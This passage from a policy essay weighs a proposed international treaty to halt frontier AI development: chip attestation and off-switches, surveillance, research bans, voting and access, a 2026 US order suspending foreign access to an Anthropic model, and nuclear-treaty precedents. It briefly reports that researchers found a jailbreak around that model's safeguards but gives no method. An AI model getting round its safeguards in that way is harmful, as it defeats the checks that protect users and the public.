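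But MIRI wants an agreement that is easy to change. Scher and colleagues write that limiting the number of parties whose consent is needed makes the agreement more flexible. They also expect that the research restrictions may have to cover other approaches to AI if those start to look dangerous. This flexibility is sensible for safety, since nobody knows whether 10^24 FLOP is the right limit, but it would also make the agreement easier to misuse. Even perfect attestation would not answer the objection, although making some changes to the treaty much harder than others would weaken it considerably.

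### Switching chips off

A perfectly reliable off switch for AI chips gives more power to whoever controls it than an unreliable one would. A hospital, newspaper or government that depended on AI would have to consider what might happen if it displeased the people who could turn its chips off.

Buterin's scheme largely solves this problem for individual owners, because the three bodies could not punish one owner without shutting down everyone else. But any one of the three could cause a worldwide shutdown by refusing to sign. If each body independently had a 1% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 3% a year.

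If the chips needed only two of the three signatures, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would fall to about 0.03%, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous project. The percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers, making an unjustified shutdown harder also makes a justified one harder.

MIRI's draft would allow a selective switch that the council could use on chips it was unable to verify. This does less damage than a worldwide shutdown, but the council could use it to threaten a particular company or country. Advocates can answer that the United States and China would have to agree, and that each would stop the other from abusing the power. That is a good safeguard for those two countries, but people in a third country would be less protected because the two might agree to put pressure on it.

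### Records that build up

Inspectors would still keep records of where chips are and perhaps how long they ran. One entry reveals little, but MIRI's draft would require governments to update these records at least every 90 days. A ten-year halt would produce about 40 versions, which together would show when an owner expanded, moved equipment or shut down. The machines also leave traces because, as Gloria Z points out, encrypting a chip's memory hides the contents but not the pattern in which the chip reads them.

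Most people would lose little privacy, because the register would mainly list companies, universities and governments. Rules could require inspectors to delete old records, and zero-knowledge proofs could confirm some totals without revealing the entries. Deletion would make it harder to investigate past cheating, so the two governments might resist it. The privacy objection would become much more serious if better algorithms made it necessary to lower the limit to a single chip, since the register might then include people's homes.

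### Searching for hidden chips

Attestation works only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for the rest. They say voluntary reporting would never be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They add that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so accounting for 99% of the world's supply might still leave enough for a secret project.

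They defend this surveillance partly by noting that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, "including against U.S. persons". This is a poor reply to civil libertarians, many of whom have spent years trying to limit that same surveillance.

A better reply is that the search could focus on equipment rather than messages, and that governments could require a warrant for anything more intrusive. Attestation would let agencies rule out known data centres. They would still be tempted to intercept communications, because if a state hid a data centre well, they might be able to find it only through the people who worked there.

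### Research and free speech

Privacy-preserving hardware has no bearing on MIRI's proposed research ban, which restricts what people may investigate and publish. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it unavoidable. Two American court cases show how such a ban might fare, though neither produced a settled rule.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren still blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, in which case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot".

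That is very close to MIRI's argument, and it persuaded a court. But about six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The judge's reasoning gives advocates of a research ban some support, but the outcome gives them very little. An AI discovery would also be harder to keep secret, because many more people understand how to train AI models than understood hydrogen bombs in 1979.

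*Bernstein v. United States* began in 1995, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting it online could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that computer code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional, because officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadlines, and did not have to defend their decisions in court. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

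Narayanan and Kapoor use the wider fight over encryption as a warning. The government feared that encryption would help criminals, and proposed back doors so it could read private messages. After the restrictions ended, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent has limits, since one technology turning out well does not prove that another will.

American courts do not let a treaty override constitutional rights, so these issues would arise even if every country signed. The *Bernstein* rulings suggest improvements to MIRI's ban, such as precise definitions, short deadlines and a right of appeal. But precise definitions would also help cheaters, because a detailed list of forbidden training methods would show them which ones were worth trying.

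The research ban would still require officials to watch people. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, and wants methods that are as unintrusive as possible. This limits how many people are affected but doesn't help those who are. A hardwired pause without a research ban would avoid this surveillance but might not last as long.

### Would a race be worse for freedom?

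MIRI's broadest reply is that the risk of authoritarianism is greater without a halt. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with a government. If the company could control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power and be hard to remove. A halt would give governments time to prepare institutions that could prevent this.

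MIRI argues only that the alternative to a halt is worse. That might outweigh the surveillance objection, but it does not answer it, because it does not show that a halt could work without the powers that worry critics. Someone can accept MIRI's claim and still object to every one of those powers.

MIRI's own assumptions also weaken the comparison. Only a superintelligence that obeys its owners could make them dictators, and MIRI thinks developers are not on track to build one that obeys anybody. Suppose a race had a 50% chance of producing superintelligence, developers had a 20% chance of controlling it, and whoever did so had a 50% chance of seizing permanent power. The risk of dictatorship from the race would then be 5%. The halt would be safer in this respect only if its institutions had less than a 5% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. They might well meet that standard, but Barnett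 and Belrose would want an argument that they do.

The other 40% in this example is the chance of a superintelligence that nobody controls, which is the danger that mainly motivates MIRI. If that figure were anywhere near right, it would justify a great deal of intrusion. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation itself, because they do not think governments should restrict freedom based on probabilities like these.

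Critics can also reject the choice between a halt and an unchecked race. Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, and Buterin would build the means to halt AI development but not use it until there were warning signs. Scher and colleagues doubt that the warning would come in time, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A late halt would also have to cover inference, which requires more intrusive monitoring. That gives civil libertarians a reason to prefer an early halt even if all they want is less surveillance, so it should interest them more than the prospect of a dictator with a superintelligence. But it will persuade only those who think a dangerous model is likely to arrive soon.

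## Would an international agency give other countries access and a vote?

Better verification would protect people's data, but it would not help a country that had no advanced AI and no say in the rules. Advocates propose an international agency that would offer those countries "shared access". The phrase can mean the use of AI systems and chips, or a vote on where the training limit is, who gets an exemption and when the halt ends.

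A country can have either access to advanced AI or a vote on its rules without having the other. Anyone who pays for a chatbot can use it, for example, but the company sets the terms. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) assign the two jobs to separate bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, while an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check that countries followed them. A government could get models from the collaborative and still have little influence over the standards.

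### What members would get

The collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would provide AI systems, and perhaps develop new ones, for societies that private developers have little reason to serve. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries.

They expect this to be difficult. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a weapon, so the collaborative might have to withhold some of its most useful systems. A free model is also of little use to people without reliable internet, computers or training, so the collaborative would have to support education and infrastructure too.

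Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It would promote research, access and benefit-sharing, and it would monitor whether countries regulated their AI developers properly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

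That would be a powerful incentive. Belfield notes that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But this concentration would also make it easy to withhold chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

Robert Trager and co-authors made a similar proposal in 2023, for an international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips.

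In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes a joint international laboratory, a tribunal to settle disputes and a 20-year ban on superintelligence.

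| Design | Who could train the most powerful models? | What would a member gain? | What would a non-party lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Nobody | Permission to own AI chips under inspection | AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies, and perhaps the collaborative | AI systems and help with using them | The collaborative's help |
| Belfield's agency | Companies in certified countries, and perhaps later a US-led project | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | Advanced chips |
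| Trager's certification | Companies in certified countries | Trade in AI products and chips | Much of that trade |
| MAGIC | Only the consortium | A share of the benefits | A share of the benefits |

The designs that offer the most access are mostly not halts. Belfield wants extra scrutiny for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the size at which MIRI would ban them, so a newcomer would have far more room to catch up. MAGIC would stop everyone else from developing advanced AI but would keep producing new systems to share. Under MIRI's draft, members could share only existing models and any new ones developers made within the limit.

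### Votes in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft comes closest to the halt under debate and has the most detailed rules. Its Executive Council begins with the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either can block any proposal. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues leave open who might join later.

| | Council members | Other members | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
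| Amending the treaty | Every council member must agree | May make suggestions, which the council can ignore | No role |
| AI chips | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring | Sales normally refused |
| Chipmaking equipment | Every council member must approve each transfer | Every council member must approve each transfer | Sales normally refused |
| Agency's regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
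| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and loss of all large chip clusters | 12 months' notice, and loss of all large chip clusters | Does not apply |

Other members would have some influence. They could attend a review conference every three years and file complaints, which the accused country would have to answer within five days. The council could also invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote.

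Every member would also have a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict. This is the closest the draft comes to giving every member a say, and it applies to one of the most controversial parts of the treaty. But the United States or China could veto the division's decisions.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors. The resemblance is slight, because that board has 35 members and none has a veto.

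Taiwan would be in an especially odd position, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with nuclear treaties. Taiwan would then have no veto over the rules it had to follow, although China would have one.

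The draft's promise of access is also weak. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but no article obliges a member to share a model, sell chips or help anyone pay for them. Under the article on safety tests, members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Chip sales between members have a "presumption of approval", meaning officials would normally allow them.

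So membership mainly lets a country keep or buy AI chips when it otherwise could not. This matters a great deal to France or India, but much less to a country that cannot afford a data centre.

### Countries that refuse to join

A non-party could not buy AI chips from members or, in most cases, the equipment to make them. Members would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in most modern phones and laptops. The draft contains no presumption that the technical body would refuse these sales, but the permission requirement could make ordinary electronics harder to get.

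People in countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. Scher and colleagues say that members could end this as well, and could cut those countries off from finished AI models.

If a non-party trained a large model anyway, the draft would allow members to take "protective actions", which could include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government.

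The draft would let members use force only against an attempt to build superintelligence, but it assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is making such an attempt. Suppose a country that never signed used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model in its own languages. That is less computation than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, but twice the limit. Under the draft, members could treat the project as a threat to everyone on Earth.

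A member could also act without asking the council first. The council would review the action afterwards but could punish misuse only by consensus. The draft does not require an accused council member to step aside, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues defend these powers by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it. They also think that stating the consequences openly makes an attack less likely to be necessary. If they are right about the danger, few governments would let a rival build a superintelligence, regardless of any treaty.

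Even so, the threat of force makes it hard to call access a benefit of membership. Scher and colleagues describe the chance to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join, but a government that joins for this reason has not really been offered a share in AI.

### Would more votes make a halt too slow?

The case for a two-member council rests partly on speed. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the technical body might have to lower the limit within days. The director-general could lower it alone for 30 days, but after that the council would have to agree.

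Adding vetoes would greatly slow the council. Suppose each member had a 90% chance of supporting a sensible change, independently of the others. With two members, the council would pass it 81% of the time. With five it would pass 59% of the time, with 15 it would pass 21%, and with 35 only 2.5%.

But a country can have a vote without having a veto. Suppose a council had 15 members, the United States and China kept their vetoes, and a change needed at least eight votes. If each member had the same 90% chance of voting in favour, the change would pass about 81% of the time, hardly less often than if only the United States and China voted. This is because the other 13 members would almost always provide the six additional votes.

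Real countries do not vote independently. Eight governments might form a bloc and refuse to lower the limit until they got more chips. That could be dangerous in an emergency, though the 30-day rule would give the council time to bargain. But critics who raise the exclusion objection think those countries ought to have this kind of influence.

MIRI also argues that a halt cannot work without the consent of the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development. Neither would let a majority of smaller states decide how many chips it could use. This is a good reason to give both countries vetoes, but not to deny other countries a vote.

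MIRI's own estimates suggest that other countries would have some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but the halt wasn't enforced elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. After that, the halt would depend on countries outside the council.

Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to persuade nearly all of these countries to join, and to suppress dangerous projects in the rest. They may be right, but coercion takes a lot of resources and gives its targets a reason to hide what they are doing. A government that helped write the rules might be more willing to report a secret data centre.

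The draft allows the council to grow. Scher and colleagues anticipate new members with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML's chipmaking machines. Most low-income countries have no such leverage, so the countries with the least access to AI would probably be the last to get a vote.

One compromise would divide the decisions by subject. The United States and China could keep control of the training limit, while a larger assembly decided which medical, agricultural or local-language models deserved an exemption. The draft already allows exemptions for safe uses, but leaves them to the director-general, subject to a veto by either country. An assembly would probably make some mistakes, and a member might use an exemption to hide general-purpose training. Inspectors could reduce that risk by supervising the exempt runs, as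 the draft requires for those above the limit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Even a country with good access to AI might not be able to rely on it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a smaller group of customers. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had some safeguards removed.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the US government issued the order that Miotti recounts, barring all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

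News reports support the main points of the company's account. The Commerce Department issued the order, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed it, and calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's older models remained available.

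The reason for the order is less clear. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as minor. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and thought the jailbreak was minor because it exposed only simple software flaws that other public models could also find.

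The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable would return gradually. Mythos was cleared for American organisations, but Anthropic still had to work with the government before giving it to more partners, including foreign ones.

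The interruption is strong evidence that the United States government can cut countries off within hours, without giving them notice or a chance to object. It is weak evidence that the United States would do so to gain a political advantage, because the government cited national security, the interruption was short, and customers could use other models.

MIRI's draft would not have prevented the suspension. It limits what members may sell but does not require them to keep selling, so the United States could give the same order without violating the treaty. A halt would also make losing access more harmful, because a country that was cut off could not legally train a replacement above the limit, and other members might sabotage the project if it tried.

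### The American data-centre bill

American lawmakers have also proposed to restrict the hardware that other countries can buy. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders turned his call for a halt to new data centres into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored in the House. The bill would stop construction in the United States until Congress passed national safeguards. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already had, so the bill is not a halt in the sense used here.

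The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards of their own. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, those safeguards would have to guarantee that AI is safe and effective, protect workers and prevent harm to the environment. The sponsors say this would stop a global race.

According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, a summary of the bill, the ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage if the buyer intends to use them in AI data centres or for large-scale training. It would also apply to re-exports, in which a buyer in one country sends American equipment to another, and to sales within a single foreign country.

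The ban would affect countries very unequally. The United States could keep using thousands of existing data centres while it worked out its own safeguards. A country with hardly any could not buy American equipment for its first large one until it had passed comparable laws. That condition is fairer than an outright ban, but the country would have no vote on what those laws had to contain.

Belfield's scheme also makes access to chips conditional on regulation, but an international agency would certify each country. This would be an improvement only if the agency applied the same standard to everyone and other countries had some influence over it. If the United States controlled the agency, the result might be much the same.

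The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber and reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. The House version went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill still suggests what some American supporters of a moratorium want. They present it as protection against powerful technology companies, but the export ban would restrict countries that have few such companies.

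### Making access hard to take away

An agency could make access more secure in several ways, but most of them would also make the halt harder to enforce.

A government that had a local copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it would not need a foreign company's permission to keep using it. This kind of access already exists for models with public weights.

For other models, a local copy would remove some important protections. Anthropic's plan for Fable relied on detecting jailbreaks quickly and shutting them down, and the company kept customers' data for 30 days to help it do so. It could not do this for a copy on a foreign government's computers. No one could recall the copy if the model turned out to be dangerous, and the weights might be easier to steal from one of 50 countries than from one company.

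A country with its own data centre could keep running local models even if a foreign cloud company refused to serve it. But it could also use the chips for forbidden training. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries would have less than two weeks to react.

The remote off switch that MIRI wants would solve this problem, but it would also let the council cut off a country's access. The hardwired pause's inference-only chips would be a better compromise, because a country could safely keep them beyond anyone else's control.

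AI chips also usually last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so a country would need a reliable supply of replacements. If the council used its power to limit chip production, a country without a seat would have no vote on how many replacements it could expect.

A treaty could let a country challenge a suspension through binding arbitration, before judges whom neither side controlled. This would discourage arbitrary decisions, but the judges might also order a supplier to restore a dangerous model. To avoid that, the treaty could let the supplier suspend access immediately, with the suspension ending after 30 days unless the judges renewed it. MIRI's draft has a similar time limit for emergency changes to the training limit.

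A 30-day rule would have made no difference to Fable, which was suspended for less than 30 days. It would help in a longer dispute, but only if the losing government obeyed. No tribunal can force the United States to sell chips, but the agency could make a refusal less damaging, for example by letting the refused country train a replacement under supervision.

Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank as one precedent for their collaborative. The bank stores reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply has failed. An AI agency could keep a similar reserve of approved models and spare chips in several neutral countries, and provide them to any member that had followed the rules but lost its supplier.

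A reserve would be easier to monitor than 100 national data centres, because inspectors would have fewer places to visit. It would still be an attractive target for thieves, and its host could seize the chips. The agency would also need legal rights to the models and an agreement that the supplier's government could not block their release. Without that agreement, an order like the one in June 2026 could shut the reserve down too.

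Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could put some of their own AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either power left the treaty. They intend this to discourage withdrawal, but it would also give the hosts some leverage over access. A host could refuse to return the chips if it was wrongly denied access. The two powers would have to trust the host not to threaten this in unrelated disputes, which may be why the idea appears only in the commentary, not in the draft.

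## What did earlier peaceful-use bargains deliver?

Advocates of an international AI agency borrow heavily from the peaceful-use bargain in nuclear diplomacy. That bargain is more than 50 years old, which is long enough to check what countries received in return for giving up the bomb.

### What the nuclear treaty promises

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has two classes of member. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear state. The main exchange is in four articles of the text, which the UN's disarmament office publishes in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

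- **Article II (renunciation):** Non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- **Article III (inspection):** Non-nuclear states let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. Members may supply them with such material, or the special equipment for processing it, only under those checks.
- **Article IV (peaceful technology):** All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others must do so, especially in non-nuclear states.
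- **Article VI (disarmament):** All members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of non-nuclear states much more precisely than the promises they got in return. The original members had 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements, which then had to take effect within 18 months. Article IV doesn't specify any sum of money, and Article VI sets no deadline for ending the arms race beyond "at an early date".

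Non-nuclear states also have little power to improve the terms. An amendment needs the support of most members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear states originally had some leverage because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A country can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

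### What non-nuclear countries received

Most of the organised help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains staff, sends experts and supplies equipment. Its main source of money is the Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree on a yearly target, and each country has a suggested share, but contributions are voluntary. The target for 2025 was €98 million, according to the resolution in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024).

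The figures through 2024 come from the statistical supplement to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The 2025 payment rate comes from a statement by the G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries.

| Year | Target | Paid | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | €69.8 million | €65.6 million | 94.1% |
| 2018 | €85.7 million | €79.3 million | 92.6% |
| 2021 | €89.6 million | €85.5 million | 95.5% |
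| 2024 | €96.0 million | €91.2 million | 95.0% |
| 2025 | €98.0 million | About €97.6 million | 99.6% |

Between 2015 and 2024, members paid about €828 million of the €869 million target. That is a good record for a voluntary fund, though a few countries provide most of the money. In 2024, 111 of 177 members paid their full share and 50 paid nothing. The United States and China together provided 41% of the money. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each paid more than five times their small shares, while Spain, whose share was almost €2 million, paid nothing that year.

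The larger problem is that the target is low. The programme had €135 million in 2024, including donations for particular projects and some other income. The IAEA told its board that the programme supported 151 countries and territories that year, so the average was less than €900,000 each. A modern radiotherapy machine can cost more than that. The target also rose by only 16% between 2016 and 2025, while prices in the euro area rose by more than a quarter.

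Health and nutrition received the most attention in 2024, followed by food and farming. Nearly half of cancer patients need radiotherapy, according to DevelopmentAid's summary of the agency's annual report, but many countries have too few machines or none. The agency's Rays of Hope initiative, which began in Africa in 2022, provides equipment and supports "anchor centres" that help other hospitals in their region. There are now 18 of these centres, 11 of them in G-77 countries.

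In farming, the agency supports the sterile insect technique. Technicians breed large numbers of a pest, sterilise the males with radiation and release them. Wild females that mate with them have no offspring, so the population shrinks. In the 1990s this helped eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, from Zanzibar's main island. Other projects measure isotopes in groundwater to work out where it came from and how long it has been underground.

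This help is useful, and almost none of it would bring a country closer to a bomb. But it is unlikely to be the reason countries gave up nuclear weapons, because the programme is open to IAEA members whether or not they have joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency but never joined the treaty. India's ambassador delivered one of the G-77's statements about the programme in June 2026.

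In the other statement, the group complained that the money was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". It objected to the programme's growing reliance on donations outside the fund, whose share of the programme's resources rose from 15% in 2015 to 25% in 2024. It also accused some members of arbitrarily delaying or denying equipment and refusing visas to experts and trainees from developing countries.

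Donors also have complaints. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said EU countries and the European Commission had given more than €26 million in 2025, and called for clearer priorities and better ways to measure results. The G-77 rejects any conditions on the help.

### Controls that suppliers added

Under Article III, exporters may sell special nuclear equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection, but the treaty does not list the equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 countries met informally in Vienna to agree on a list. They became the Zangger Committee, which defends its work as interpreting and carrying out Article III.

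In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, outside the treaty, and agreed to restrain exports of the most sensitive technology, including equipment for enriching uranium. These limits could apply even to a country that had accepted full inspection.

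Many non-nuclear states think this changed the deal after they had signed it. At the NPT's 2026 review conference, Indonesia spoke for the treaty members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. In the group's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), Indonesia described peaceful cooperation as part of a "grand bargain" and complained of "undue restrictions", including "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The group argues in *Safeguards* (2025) that inspection already provides credible assurance, so a country that has accepted it should not face further limits on what it can buy.

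The suppliers had good reason to tighten the rules, since India's test showed that equipment sold for research could help make a bomb, but they alone decided how strict to make them.

India had a more basic objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In "Against Nuclear Apartheid", published in *Foreign Affairs* after India's 1998 nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh argued that the treaty made nuclear weapons legitimate for a few countries and banned them for the rest. India could join only by giving up its weapons, because its first test came after the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states.

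In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons and military sites closed. The exemption increased oversight somewhat, but it also gave a country that had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty one of the main benefits of joining. The United States, one of the treaty's founders, had pressed for the exemption. The Non-Aligned statement of 2026 does not name India, but it calls for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty that have not accepted inspection.

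The Non-Aligned states also complain that confidential information from inspections has leaked, and they say nobody should receive it without the IAEA's authorisation. MIRI's draft for a halt would instead require its technical body to give the United States and China everything it collected.

### Slow disarmament

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). This large reduction mostly followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between the two countries that were separate from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal, and the treaty does not make them accept the inspections it requires of other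 members.

The agreements between the United States and Russia have since broken down. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped allowing inspections under it in 2022 (Wasil, Peter Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Richer non-nuclear countries are dissatisfied too. A joint working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls progress inadequate, "particularly under the disarmament pillar".

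In May 2026, NPT members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The main obstacle was Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats said that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under inspection. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In November, the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

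The NPT can survive a failed review conference. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes how a much earlier conference failed around the time of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the next one reached agreement.

Iran's programme is a more troubling precedent for anyone who wants to copy the bargain. An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and his co-authors. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept much closer inspection. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits. Inspectors had to leave the country when its facilities were attacked in June 2025, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for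 Resources*.

Iran had cheated before 2002, so the other governments had reason to distrust it. Still, complying and accepting inspections did not protect it from renewed sanctions and then an attack. MIRI's draft would let members attack data centres, and the Iranian case suggests that doing so could end their inspectors' access.

### Did the treaty stop the spread of the bomb?

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991.

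Defenders give the treaty much of the credit. In *Recommitting to the NPT*, Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and Neuneck (2026) write that it has "significantly constrained" the spread of nuclear weapons. They belong to the council of Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works for disarmament. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), credits the treaty with an "enormous contribution", though China is one of the five countries whose weapons the treaty permits.

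The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a similar treaty for AI, disputes this. It points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the original five, and argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the number. According to the article, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and most South Koreans now want their country to have its own.

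Counting all four countries as failures of the treaty is misleading, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Israel probably had its first weapon before the treaty opened for signature. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Still, the three that never joined fit the newspaper's broader point that countries determined to have nuclear weapons can stay out of the treaty.

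American protection is a good explanation for Germany or Japan but a weaker one for Sweden and Switzerland, which had no formal American guarantee, explored building a bomb and then joined the treaty. The effects of protection and the treaty are also hard to separate. In the 1970s American pressure helped to end a secret weapons programme in South Korea, a country under American protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, making a commitment that inspectors could check.

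Neither side of this dispute gives much credit to technical help such as cancer clinics or sterile insects for pest control. A country without the bomb benefits if its neighbours have none either, which is probably a stronger reason to join than any technical help. The same could be true of a halt if governments came to believe that superintelligence endangered them. If they did not, the nuclear record gives little reason to think that modest help would persuade them to join.

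### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries had produced most of these chemicals. Poorer countries were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers and did not want to pay to fix a problem they had hardly caused.

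The protocol and its 1990 amendment dealt with this in several ways:

1. Rich countries went first. With a few exceptions, they had to stop producing and importing new CFCs by 1996. Developing countries whose use per person was low had until 2010.
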